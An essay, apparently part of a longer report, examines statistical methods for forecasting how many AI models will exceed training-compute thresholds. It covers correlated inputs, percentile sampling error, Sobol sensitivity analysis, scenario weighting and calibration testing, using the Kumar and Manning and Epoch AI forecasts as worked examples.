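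The program varies $k$ from 0.9 to 1.1 but always allocates compute among models according to a power law. If developers began to train a few enormous models and hundreds of small ones, with little in between, no value of $k$ in that range would produce that pattern.

### Inputs that move together

Most simple simulations draw each input separately, which assumes that the inputs are independent. Dong and Nakayama, in *A Tutorial on Quantile Estimation via Monte Carlo*, describe the general case, in which a program draws all the inputs from a joint distribution that specifies how they depend on one another. Independence is a special case that saves the forecaster from estimating correlations, but it isn't necessarily the most cautious choice.

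The largest-model share and the growth of compute could well be correlated, either positively or negatively. The share rises with growth if compute is growing quickly because one company is outspending all the others, but falls if the growth comes from investors funding many new developers.

The size of the 2028 frontier, $sC$, shows how much this matters. Assume that the bounds of 0.05 and 0.50 are two standard deviations from the centre of the lognormal. The 90% interval for the share then extends a factor of 2.6 either side of its median. Four years of growth at a constant but uncertain rate make total compute uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 either way, so the largest model of 2028 is uncertain as follows:

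| Share and growth | Factor either side of the median |
|---|---|
| Rise and fall together | 5.8 |
| Independent | 3.5 |
| Move in opposite directions | 1.1 |

The effect is reversed for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP. Faster growth raises that count and a higher share lowers it, so the interval is narrowest if growth and share rise and fall together. Wrongly assuming that they are independent can therefore make one published interval too wide and another too narrow.

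Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't model interactions between investment, chip price-performance and the length of training runs, although high investment might lead to better chips and shorter runs. Its aggressive scenario does combine high investment with many models near the frontier, and its conservative scenario combines low investment with few such models. Epoch AI chose the conservative combination because it gives the lowest counts, and notes that this combination isn't necessarily likely.

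Inputs that are each reasonable can also be impossible in combination. After drafting its scenarios, Epoch AI added up the power that all the projected models would need in 2030 and found the total too high in both the median and aggressive scenarios. It then cut the hardware investment it assumed for the largest run in 2030 by half in the aggressive scenario, to $1 trillion, and by about a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion. Kumar and Manning's design makes this kind of check easier because total compute is fixed before the program creates any models, but someone still has to check whether there will be enough chips and power for that total.

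Draws for different models or years can be correlated too. Denain and Wu converted training compute into dollars using the hourly price of a chip, which they put between $1.50 and $3.00 with 80% probability. In each of their 50,000 simulations, they drew one price and applied it to every model, reasoning that prices depend mostly on the market at the time. With a shared price, a company's total cost is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. If they had drawn a separate price for each of ten equally large models, the errors would have mostly cancelled, and the factor would have been about 1.15.

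As with the growth rate, a program can draw the largest-model share once per run or again every year. With the bounds again at two standard deviations and every other input fixed, the formula gives a 90% interval of 88 to 317 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 with a single draw, and about 122 to 252 with yearly draws. The published interval, 103 to 306, is closer to the single-draw result. If the bounds are instead the 5th and 95th percentiles, the published interval falls between the two results, so its width alone isn't enough to determine how the program draws the share.

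A single draw for all years is also more realistic than a separate draw for each year, because the number of companies that can afford a frontier training run changes slowly. A year in which compute is spread across many of them will usually be followed by another. But a single draw rules out any trend in concentration during the forecast. Drawing a share for 2025 and letting it drift from year to year would be better.

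### How many runs are enough

The percentiles themselves have a sampling error, because another 1,000 runs with different random numbers would give slightly different values. Dong and Nakayama give the variance of an estimated percentile for large $n$ as

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n\,f^2},$$

where $p$ is the percentile as a fraction, $n$ is the number of runs and $f$ is the probability density of the results at that percentile. Where results are sparse, $f$ is small and the error is large. For this reason the ends of an interval are harder to pin down than the median, and the long upper tail is harder than the lower one.

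If the counts are roughly lognormal on each side of the median, the sampling errors for Kumar and Manning's headline forecast are as follows:

| Published figure | Range of results from repeating the 1,000 runs, nine times in ten |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile, 103 | 100 to 106 |
| Median, 165 | 161 to 169 |
| 95th percentile, 306 | 294 to 319 |

A forecaster can estimate this error without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution of results. The number of runs that fall below the true 5th percentile follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7, so the true percentile lies between the 39th and 62nd smallest results about nine times in ten. The forecaster can look up those two results in the sorted list.

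These sampling errors are small compared with the effect of drawing the share yearly or changing its distribution, so 1,000 runs are enough for the headline interval. It could fairly be written as "about 100 to 300 models", since the third digit of 306 is noise. Sampling error matters more in comparisons. If a forecaster changes an assumption, runs the simulation another 1,000 times and sees the lower bound move from 103 to 107, the change in assumption may have had no effect. Using the same random numbers in both versions removes most of this noise.

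Estimating more extreme percentiles takes more runs. Only about ten of 1,000 results lie above the 99th percentile, so an official who wants to know about a one-in-a-hundred outcome should ask for at least 10,000 runs. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the sampling error and, for a model this simple, takes almost no extra computing time. According to Dong and Nakayama, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires safety assessments based on Monte Carlo simulation to account for sampling error. An analyst can do this by giving a confidence interval for the percentile.

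## Finding which assumptions move the interval

The percentiles of a simulation show how uncertain a forecast is, given its inputs, but not which inputs cause that uncertainty. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures the spread of a model's results, from sensitivity analysis, which measures how much of that spread comes from each input. A forecaster can use sensitivity analysis to decide which inputs deserve more research and which can safely stay at a single value.

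### Changing one input at a time

In the most common test, the forecaster sets every input to its central value, moves one of them to a low and then a high value, and records how the result changes. The test takes little computation and is easy to interpret, because any change must come from the input that moved. It is sufficient if the effects of the inputs add up.

For model counts they don't. Take $k$, the exponent in Kumar and Manning's simulation that divides training compute between large and small models. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest get about 90% of the compute if $k$ is 1 and about 75% if it is 0.6. With the count approximation from the last section, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 is as follows:

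| | Central compute path | Twice as much compute in every year |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 162 | 179 |
| $k = 0.6$ | 373 | 497 |

Starting from the top left, doubling the compute adds 17 models and lowering $k$ adds 211. Adding both increases to the starting count gives 390 models, but making the two changes together gives 497. Extra compute has a much larger effect when more of it goes to smaller models, and a test that holds $k$ at 1 can't show this.

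Varying one input at a time leaves more combinations untested as the number of inputs grows. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* gives a geometric argument for this. If the possible values of three inputs form a cube, the points reached by varying one input at a time all lie within the largest sphere that fits inside it, which fills about half the cube. With six inputs the equivalent sphere fills 8% of the space, and with ten only 0.25%. The argument somewhat overstates how much is missed, because the corners of the cube are combinations of extreme values, which are unlikely if the inputs are independent.

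Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third of the sensitivity analyses in them changed one input at a time. In medicine and economics, researchers often paired this kind of test with a full Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch AI and Kumar and Manning also combine the two, so their intervals reflect combinations of inputs that their sensitivity tests don't cover.

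### Changing inputs together

The small table above is a joint test, which covers every combination of a few chosen values. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three values for each of six inputs make 729 combinations, and the forecaster still has to judge how likely each one is.

A Monte Carlo simulation varies all its random inputs together, so a forecaster who saves the inputs of every run can check afterwards which ones move the interval. With 1,000 runs, the forecaster can compare the inputs of the 50 highest-count runs with those of the other 950. If nearly all the high runs have a low largest-model share but ordinary growth rates, the share is driving the top of the interval. This comparison needs no extra runs, but it can't show the effect of inputs that the simulation holds fixed.

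### Dividing up the variance

A variance decomposition puts numbers on the comparison. Let $Y$ be the result, such as the model count, and $X_i$ one of the inputs. The first-order Sobol index of $X_i$, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(E[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the average result at each value of $X_i$, with all the other inputs still varying. An index of 0.7 means that learning the true value of $X_i$ would reduce the variance of $Y$ by 70% on average. If the inputs are independent and their effects add up, the indices sum to 1. Otherwise the sum is lower, and the remainder comes from interactions such as the one between compute and $k$. A second index, the total index, includes them:

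$$S_{Ti} = \frac{E\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all inputs except $X_i$, so the total index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if every other input were known. Before fixing an input at one value, a forecaster should check its total index, because an input with a low first-order index can still matter through interactions.

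A forecaster can estimate the first-order index from saved runs by sorting 1,000 of them by growth rate, splitting them into 20 groups of 50 and averaging the count in each group. The estimate is the variance of the 20 averages divided by the variance of all 1,000 counts. An input with no effect would score about 2% by chance, so this method can't separate small effects from noise.

Kumar and Manning's reruns and the count approximation allow a rough calculation of how much each assumption contributes to the spread in their headline count. If each run keeps the same growth rate and largest-model share throughout, the share accounts for about 87% of the variance in the logarithm of the count above 10^25 FLOP, growth for 8% and $k$ for 5%. For the training compute of the largest model in 2028, the share accounts for 57% and growth for 43%, under the spreads assumed in the last section.

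Growth contributes so little to the headline interval partly because the simulation draws it from a narrow range, 3.3x to 4.9x. With the broader range suggested earlier, 2.5x to 6.5x, its share of the variance would rise from 8% to about a third, with nothing else in the model changed. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) points out that users must specify the input distributions, so the indices are useful only if they change little when those distributions change. A low index can mean that an input has little effect or that the forecaster was overconfident about it.

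Variance is also a questionable measure of uncertainty when results are lopsided. In one case in *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024), wind speed ranked far above humidity on the variance-based Sobol index, because fixing the wind speed removed a long tail of extreme results. Humidity ranked higher under two methods that compare whole distributions, and wind speed was only somewhat ahead under a third. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) reports that variance can also be a poor measure when results have several peaks. That would apply to a forecast that mixes growth of 3.4x with growth of 6.3x.

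Taking the logarithm of the result removes most of the tail. It also steadies the estimates, which a few extreme runs can distort in a small sample. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) tested outputs with a skewness of 6.3 or more. The distortion was mild with 1,000 samples in the least skewed case, but the most extreme case needed 100,000. Kumar and Manning's count above 10^25 FLOP has a skewness of only about 1 if it is roughly lognormal.

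When inputs are correlated, Sobol indices no longer divide the variance cleanly among them. If growth and the largest-model share tend to rise together, for example, part of the variance is due to both. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) describes an alternative from game theory. Roughly, the analyst adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and credits each with the extra variance it explains when added, averaged over all the orders. The credits are never negative and always sum to the total variance, but estimating them can take many more runs.

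Officials use the ends of the interval rather than the variance, so it is often better to test directly how much each input moves those ends. The forecaster fixes one input at its median, reruns the simulation and reports the new interval. In the rough calculation above, the headline interval extends a factor of about 2.0 either side of the median. Fixing growth reduces the factor to 1.9, and fixing the largest-model share reduces it to 1.3.

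### Kumar and Manning's reruns

Kumar and Manning tested four of their assumptions by rerunning the simulation. For growth, they varied the weight on the historical rate of 6.3x, which is 0.25 in the main forecast, with the rest going to the 3.4x estimate. These are the running totals for the end of 2028, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Training compute above | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.33 | Weight 0.5 |
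|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 150 (88 to 268) | 178 (106 to 305) | 195 (115 to 363) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 64 (34 to 123) | 87 (50 to 152) | 101 (58 to 189) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 15 (2 to 37) | 30 (13 to 57) | 41 (21 to 77) |
| 10^28 FLOP | 0 (0 to 4) | 4 (0 to 9) | 8 (0 to 17) |

(One caption in the paper reverses the weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The appendix text and the lower counts both indicate that 6.3x has the smaller one.)

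The central growth rate rises from about 3.7x in the first column to 4.85x in the last, which gives about three times as much compute after four years. The reruns already differ in 2024, with 20 models above 10^25 FLOP in one and 26 in the other, so the simulation seems to apply the growth rate from 2023, and the difference in compute may be closer to fourfold.

At the higher growth rate, the median number of models rises by 30% for the 10^25 FLOP threshold, by 58% for 10^26 and by a factor of 2.7 for 10^27. The growth rate matters most near the frontier, where it affects the year in which the first models cross a threshold. Most of the models above 10^25 FLOP by 2028 would exceed that threshold at either rate. The growth assumption therefore matters less to a European official concerned with the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold than to someone forecasting the first models above 10^28 FLOP.

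Neither growth estimate appears on its own in these reruns. The tested rates cover less than half the distance between 3.4x and 6.3x on a logarithmic scale. In the tested range, the medians follow almost a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the growth rate. Extending that line gives the following rough figures:

| Training compute above | 3.4x alone | 6.3x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 137 | 238 |
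| 10^26 FLOP | 53 | 136 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 7 | 66 |

For 10^27 FLOP, the two sources of evidence would then differ by a factor of nine, while the published medians differ by a factor of less than three. Changing the weights also has little effect on the width of the intervals, because the noise around the average stays similar. For 10^25 FLOP, the upper end of the interval is about three times the lower end in every rerun.

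The other reruns changed how compute is divided. Their results for the end of 2028 are:

| Version | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 3 (0 to 8) |
| Largest-model share drawn uniformly | 137 (88 to 287) | 68 (39 to 142) | 4 (0 to 9) |
| More compute for training | 221 (132 to 380) | 105 (59 to 183) | 7 (0 to 20) |
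| $k$ between 0.5 and 0.7 | 359 (205 to 637) | 113 (63 to 196) | 1 (0 to 6) |

Drawing the largest-model share from a uniform distribution instead of a lognormal one lowers the headline median by 17% but the upper end by only 6%, because both versions allow shares as low as 0.05. According to the appendix, the program redraws any lognormal value outside the bounds, so the bounds are strict. Kumar and Manning set the upper bound at 0.50 to accommodate GPT-3, which accounted for about 46% of recorded training compute in 2020. They set the lower bound at 0.05, well below the 2022 value of 0.15, because low shares affect the counts so strongly. A rerun with a different lower bound would therefore have been more informative than one with a different distribution shape.

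Which assumption matters most depends on the threshold. A lower $k$ more than doubles the number of models above 10^25 FLOP and reduces the median above 10^28 from three to one. Increasing the weight on 6.3x growth has a modest effect at 10^25 FLOP and a large one at 10^28.

The row for more training compute may be wrong. In the April 2025 version of the paper, the table for that rerun is identical in every cell to the table for $k$ between 0.7 and 0.9, so at least one of them must be wrong. That was still the only version listed in the paper's submission history in January 2026, so anyone who wants to use either table should first check for a later correction.

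The duplicated numbers probably belong to the training rerun. That rerun uses the allocations in GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, in which training takes 90% of compute in 2024 and 2025 and 70% after that, instead of the main forecast's 40% and 30%. Raising the 2024 share to 90% multiplies that year's training compute by 2.25, and since the simulation fixes the year's largest model at GPT-4o's size, the number of models should roughly double. The duplicated table has a median of 46 models above 10^25 FLOP for 2024, where the other versions have 19 to 26. Changing $k$ wouldn't produce that jump, and the rerun with $k$ between 0.5 and 0.7 gives only 19. The mistake is easy to overlook because the count approximation gives about 230 models by 2028 for a $k$ of 0.8, close to the duplicated 221.

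This rerun also tests only a higher training share. Kumar and Manning suggest that GATE's share may be higher because it counts experiments as training. Denain and Wu later found that final training runs take a minority of research spending, which suggests a share below 40%, but no rerun tests a share that low. No rerun changes two assumptions at once.

### Epoch AI's six inputs and three scenarios

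Epoch AI's model has six inputs. Three differ between the conservative, median and aggressive scenarios: investment in the largest training run, the number of notable models released each year and the number of models near the frontier. The other three have the same probability distributions in all scenarios: the price-performance of hardware, the length of the largest training run and the historical distribution of compute across models. The table gives the scenario inputs and the resulting counts.

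| For 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest training run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in the year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models so far above 10^26 FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, past trends continue, with training compute growing by 4.6x a year. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction and investment then levels off. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many companies build very large models.

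The 80% intervals around these counts reflect only the second group of inputs. Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis shows how much this leaves out by moving one input at a time between two extremes and measuring the change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. The number of models near the frontier mattered most at first but relatively little by 2030, because in all three scenarios the frontier is well past 10^26 FLOP after 2028 and most models above that level are no longer near the frontier.

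The total number of models became more important over the same period, as 10^26 FLOP went from the frontier in 2025 to an average amount in 2030. The distribution of compute across models had a large effect throughout. Investment mattered less than either but was still significant, and hardware price-performance and training time hardly mattered. Those last two are among the three inputs behind the 80% intervals, so nearly all the width must come from the third, the distribution of compute.

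The ranking depends on how far Epoch AI varied each input, and it didn't choose those ranges consistently. It varied some inputs between scenario values with no stated probability and others between their 10th and 90th percentiles. For the distribution of compute, it compared two unusual years, 2010 and 2017. Epoch AI says hardware and training time rank low because their ranges span a factor of 3 to 10, compared with about 300 for investment in 2030, but the published scenario values for investment differ by a factor of only 33. The ranking would be more reliable if Epoch AI had varied every input between the same two percentiles.

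Epoch AI lowered the investment figures because its draft scenarios needed too much power. To estimate that power, it added up the projected training compute of all models in a year, calculated how many of the best chips would have to run all year to perform it, and multiplied that number by the power each chip draws.

After the cuts, the median scenario still needs around 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, about half of what Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to use. The aggressive scenario needs hardware costing up to $13 trillion and 700 gigawatts of power, which is roughly the highest estimate of total demand that Epoch AI found in a RAND report. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely. Varying one assumption at a time would not have revealed the problem, because it came from combining many models with high investment.

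### Running a model with other people's inputs

A forecaster can also test a model by replacing its inputs with those of people who disagree. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute did this with the Direct Approach, a simulation model that Epoch AI published in 2023. The model estimates when developers will have enough compute to train transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It projects training spending, hardware performance and algorithmic progress, and compares the result with an estimate of the compute required.

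The replacement inputs came from a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and 89 experts made forecasts about catastrophic risks. Hadshar replaced three inputs and left everything else unchanged:

| | Epoch AI's default | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending a year | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Progress in algorithms, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
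| Spending on the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

Growth in spending made the most difference, closely followed by progress in algorithms. Over ten years, spending grows by a factor of 19 to 660 under the default range, but by a factor of less than three under the superforecasters' range. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since Epoch AI's are 80% intervals and the tournament's run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th across forecasters, but that difference can't explain a gap this large.

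Epoch AI's own estimate moved just as far in October 2023, when it replaced its range of 34% to 91% a year with one of 146% to 246%. It made the change because it switched to the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the very largest. The two ranges don't overlap, although both are 80% intervals produced within a few months of each other. Together with other changes to the model, the revision brought the median date forward to 2029. A forecaster who had tested the model only within the first range would have missed the values Epoch AI soon adopted.

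The rerun also exposed a disagreement that changing the inputs could not resolve. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% probability of transformative AI by 2070, but superforecasters who were asked directly gave 3.75%. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since the survey asked about a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. But many of the forecasters probably also doubted that having enough compute would be sufficient for transformative AI, an assumption built into the model's structure rather than its inputs.

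### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Climate scientists argued in 2001 over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, had published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions to 2100, treated them all as equally valid and assigned no probabilities. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that officials can't judge a risk without knowing how likely it is. He argued that if the experts who built the scenarios gave no probabilities, less qualified readers would make up their own.

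Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observations or well-understood processes, while future emissions depend on social and political choices for which no frequencies exist. In their view, experts' probabilities would therefore give a false impression of knowledge and lead people to dismiss real uncertainty.

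Epoch AI's scenarios show why Schneider was worried. An official who treats the three as equally likely gets an average of 275 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, while one who weights them 10%, 80% and 10% gets 247. The choice of weights affects the upper tail much more. If each published count is the median of its scenario and the scenarios barely overlap, the chance of more than 528 models is about 17% with equal weights and 5% with the unequal ones. The official has to pick some weights to plan, and knows less about AI investment than Epoch AI does.

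Epoch AI also collected some of the necessary judgements in March 2025, when it asked 13 of its staff for a median and an 80% interval for investment in 2028 and for the number of near-frontier models in 2027. It checked its scenarios against the averages. Turning such answers into probabilities for whole scenarios also requires an estimate of how the inputs are correlated, because the scenarios combine several extremes. If each of the three conservative inputs were a 10th percentile, the chance of all three being that low together would be one in a thousand for independent inputs and one in ten for inputs that always moved together. A reader who assumes that the conservative scenario marks the 10th percentile of the count has implicitly made an assumption about this correlation.

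The objection about frequencies seems weaker for compute over a few years than for emissions over a century. A probability can express a forecaster's degree of belief, and people will score forecasts to 2028 soon enough to learn from the results. Chip orders and construction sites also provide evidence about the next few years that nobody has about 2100.

Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about choices still holds where the reader makes the choice. Epoch AI acknowledges that its model doesn't account for how regulation affects the number of models above a threshold. If a duty to register discouraged developers from crossing 10^25 FLOP, the count would depend on whether the law imposed that duty. A legislator deciding on the duty needs one forecast with it and one without it. Averaging the two, weighted by the probability that the law passes, would hide the duty's effect on the count.

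### Choosing between one wide interval and several conditional ones

A conditional interval holds one or more assumptions fixed and covers the remaining uncertainty. The following procedure can help a forecaster decide when to publish several conditional intervals and when to combine them.

1. Write down the decision that the forecast will inform, and the threshold and date it depends on. Settle questions of definition in the resolution statement, so that they don't become uncertain inputs.
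2. List every assumption, including those the simulation holds fixed. Choose a 5th and a 95th percentile for each, using rival sources as well as the preferred one.
3. Run the simulation at both values of each assumption, with the same random numbers. Set aside any assumption that moves neither end of the interval by more than about 10%.
4. Test the remaining assumptions in pairs, and check the extreme combinations against the supply of chips and power.
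5. If the reader controls an assumption, publish a separate interval for each option and give the options no probabilities.
6. Assign probabilities to the other assumptions and draw from them in every run. Then repeat the simulation with the highest and lowest probabilities that a well-informed critic would defend.
7. If the ends of the interval stay close enough for the decision to be the same, publish the single wide interval. If they don't, publish the conditional intervals as well, with the probabilities used to combine them.

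Kumar and Manning's results for $k$ can serve as an example of the last two steps. Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether the main version or the one with $k$ between 0.5 and 0.7 better describes all models above 10^25 FLOP, including those missing from the database. Treating each published result as roughly lognormal on either side of its median, a mixture gives these totals for the end of 2028:

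| Probability of the lower $k$ | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10% | 174 | 105 to 391 |
| 25% | 192 | 107 to 485 |
| 50% | 248 | 114 to 562 |

The lower end hardly changes with the probability given to the lower $k$, so a regulator estimating the smallest team it could need can rely on the single interval. The upper end rises by 85 models if the lower $k$ has only a 10% chance, and by another 94 if it has a 25% chance. A regulator budgeting for a busy year should therefore see both conditional intervals, 103 to 306 and 205 to 637, because any single upper figure would depend mostly on how likely the forecaster thinks the lower $k$ is.

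## Judging calibration from past years and a handful of outcomes

Nobody can score a forecast for 2028 yet, so readers have to use past years to judge whether its intervals are reliable. Kumar and Manning did this with a retrodiction, running their simulation for 2020 to 2023 and comparing the results with the models in Epoch AI's database. All 24 values they checked fell inside the 90% intervals. They call this "considerable evidence" that their intervals for later years will also contain the outcomes, but it is much weaker evidence than 24 out of 24 appears to be.

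### 24 hits from four years

Half of the 24 values are running totals above fixed thresholds. Each cell below gives the observed count, then the simulation's median with its 90% interval in brackets.

| Training compute above | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2; 1 (0 to 4) | 9; 13 (8 to 27) | 29; 29 (19 to 60) | 54; 54 (36 to 128) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0; 0 (0 to 0) | 3; 2 (0 to 3) | 8; 8 (3 to 10) | 19; 22 (13 to 44) |
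| 10^25 FLOP | 0; 0 (0 to 0) | 0; 0 (0 to 0) | 0; 0 (0 to 0) | 4; 4 (0 to 5) |

The other 12 values are yearly counts of models within 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude of the largest.

Four cells in the table are zero with an interval of 0 to 0, and these intervals were almost certain to contain the outcome. In 2020, for example, GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which was 46% of the training compute recorded for that year. That year's models therefore used less than 10^24 FLOP in total, so none could have exceeded that amount.

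The retrodiction seems to have started from the recorded compute totals. Kumar and Manning don't say so, but the results for 2023 suggest it. With that year's recorded total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, the count approximation from earlier gives at most five models above 10^25 FLOP, whatever share the largest model takes, and the published 95th percentile is 5. If growth had been as uncertain as it is in the forecast, the highest count would have been about 6 after one year of growth and 10 after four. The retrodiction therefore probably tests only how the simulation divides a known amount of compute among models, while the forecast for 2028 also depends on how much compute there will be.

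The rules for dividing compute came from the same years. GPT-3, for example, determined the upper bound of the largest-model share, so a 2020 interval based on this range is very likely to contain the 2020 counts. Farmer and Lafond note that several studies have found intervals to be too narrow when forecasters base the width on a model's errors on the data used to fit it.

Kumar and Manning also excluded 2018 as an outlier, and their retrodiction starts in 2020. In 2018 a single image-recognition model, ResNet-101, accounted for about 78% of recorded training compute, far above the range of 5% to 50%. At that share, the count approximation gives about three models within a factor of ten of the largest. The published intervals for that count start at 4 or 5, so the 2018 count could well have fallen below them.

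The 24 values are also closely related to one another. Of the 54 models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2023, 29 were already in the total a year earlier. The four models above 10^25 FLOP are also among the 19 above 10^24 and the 54 above 10^23. The relationship is clearest in the three counts near the frontier, which were all well below their medians in 2020 (3 against 6, 7 against 12 and 11 against 18). In 2021 the two wider counts were about twice their medians (19 against 9 and 27 against 15). When many developers train large models in the same year, several counts rise at once, so the retrodiction provides closer to four independent outcomes than 24.

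For the retrodiction, Kumar and Manning drew the largest-model share from a uniform distribution instead of a lognormal one, so even a perfect result would support a slightly different model from the one behind the headline projection.

Kumar and Manning caution that several observed values are closer to one end of the interval than to the median, and that they often have only "six (6) data points" of historical data with which to calibrate the inputs. They do have one check from outside the fitted years. For the end of 2024, the simulation gives a median of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and an interval of 18 to 27, and Epoch AI's list at the time had 24. This is better evidence than any cell in the table, but it is only one outcome, and Kumar and Manning had set the size of the largest 2024 model to its recorded value.

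### How many outcomes a coverage test needs

Suppose that $n$ independent outcomes all fall inside their intervals. If the true coverage is $p$, the chance of this is $p^n$. The 95% lower bound on coverage is the value of $p$ for which that chance is 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent outcomes, all inside | 95% lower bound on coverage |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 24 | 88% |
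| 29 | 90% |

If the retrodiction amounts to four independent outcomes, its perfect record is compatible with nominal 90% intervals that contain the outcome less than half the time. Twenty-four independent hits would have been much better evidence, though still not quite enough to establish 90% coverage. Calibrated 90% intervals should miss 2.4 times in 24 on average, and the chance of no misses is 8%, so a reviewer might also have suspected that the intervals were too wide.

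A standard formula gives the number of independent outcomes that a set of related ones is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between one hit and another. If the six cells for each year always hit or missed together, and different years were unrelated, $\rho$ would be 0.22 and the 24 cells would provide as much information as four independent outcomes. Adding thresholds at 3 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP would then add cells to the table without adding information.

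Distinguishing good calibration from slightly poor calibration takes far more data. Suppose a reviewer wants to tell 90% coverage from 80%. The test should wrongly reject a calibrated forecaster at most 5% of the time, and it should catch a forecaster with 80% coverage 80% of the time. The number of independent outcomes needed is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9\times 0.1}+0.842\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2}}{0.9-0.8}\right)^2 \approx 69,$$

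where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 70 outcomes, the reviewer would reject the claim of 90% coverage if 12 or more fell outside. A calibrated forecaster would fail this test about 4% of the time and one with 80% coverage about 77% of the time. Someone who publishes one new annual forecast of model counts would need until the end of the century to complete it.

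Severe overconfidence can be detected with far fewer outcomes. With eight independent outcomes, a reviewer can reject the claim of 90% coverage if three or more fall outside their intervals. A calibrated forecaster would again fail this test about 4% of the time, but one whose intervals contain only half the outcomes would fail it 86% of the time. A forecasting group could realistically collect eight outcomes within a few years.

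### Epoch AI's backtest and held-out years

Epoch AI tested its projection method by fitting it only to data through 2022, then predicting how many new models in 2024 would exceed each of four high compute thresholds. The predictions were off by 5 models on average. When it used only data through 2019, before GPT-3 came out, the average error was 8.5 models.

The backtest is a better design than the retrodiction, because the test year had no influence on the fitted trend and Epoch AI compared yearly counts, which don't carry over models from earlier years. But the backtest measures the size of the errors, not how often the intervals contain the actual counts. If a projection is off by 5 models, the actual count falls inside an interval that extends 8 models either way but outside one that extends 3. Epoch AI says the backtest was also meant to evaluate calibration, but doesn't report how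 many of the actual counts fell inside the 80% intervals.

Epoch AI also simplified the model for the backtest by extending the average trend in training compute, whereas the full projection derives it from investment and the distribution of compute across models. That distribution accounts for most of the width of the published intervals, so the backtest gives little information about them. Both versions of the test were scored on 2024 with nested thresholds, so together they count as about one outcome in a test of coverage. The 2024 data were also incomplete in May 2025, though late additions are less common among the largest models.

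A forecaster could get more test forecasts from the same history by moving the cutoff forward a year at a time. Fitting the model to data through 2015 gives an interval for 2016, fitting it to data through 2016 gives one for 2017, and so on up to 2024. This produces nine forecasts, each for a year not used in fitting the model that made it.

The forecaster has to choose every input range and make every decision about outliers using only data from before each cutoff. At the end of 2018, nobody could have known that a largest-model share of 78% would turn out to be unusual. The forecaster should also use the version of the database that existed at the time, if a copy survives, because later versions include models that were missing then. Some hindsight will remain, because anyone designing a forecasting model today knows that language models came to dominate training compute and will probably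 choose a structure that suits them.

### Scoring a single outcome

Counting hits and misses discards information. Outcomes of 307 and 900 are both misses for an interval that ends at 306, and a hit doesn't show whether the interval was needlessly wide. If forecast errors are lognormal, a reviewer who uses each outcome's distance from the median needs about 50 outcomes, instead of 70, to distinguish 90% coverage from 80%.

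The interval score combines width and distance in one number. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain it for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ and an outcome $y$,

$$\mathrm{IS} = (u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,l-y)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,y-u),$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the interval. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the penalty for a miss is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearer end.

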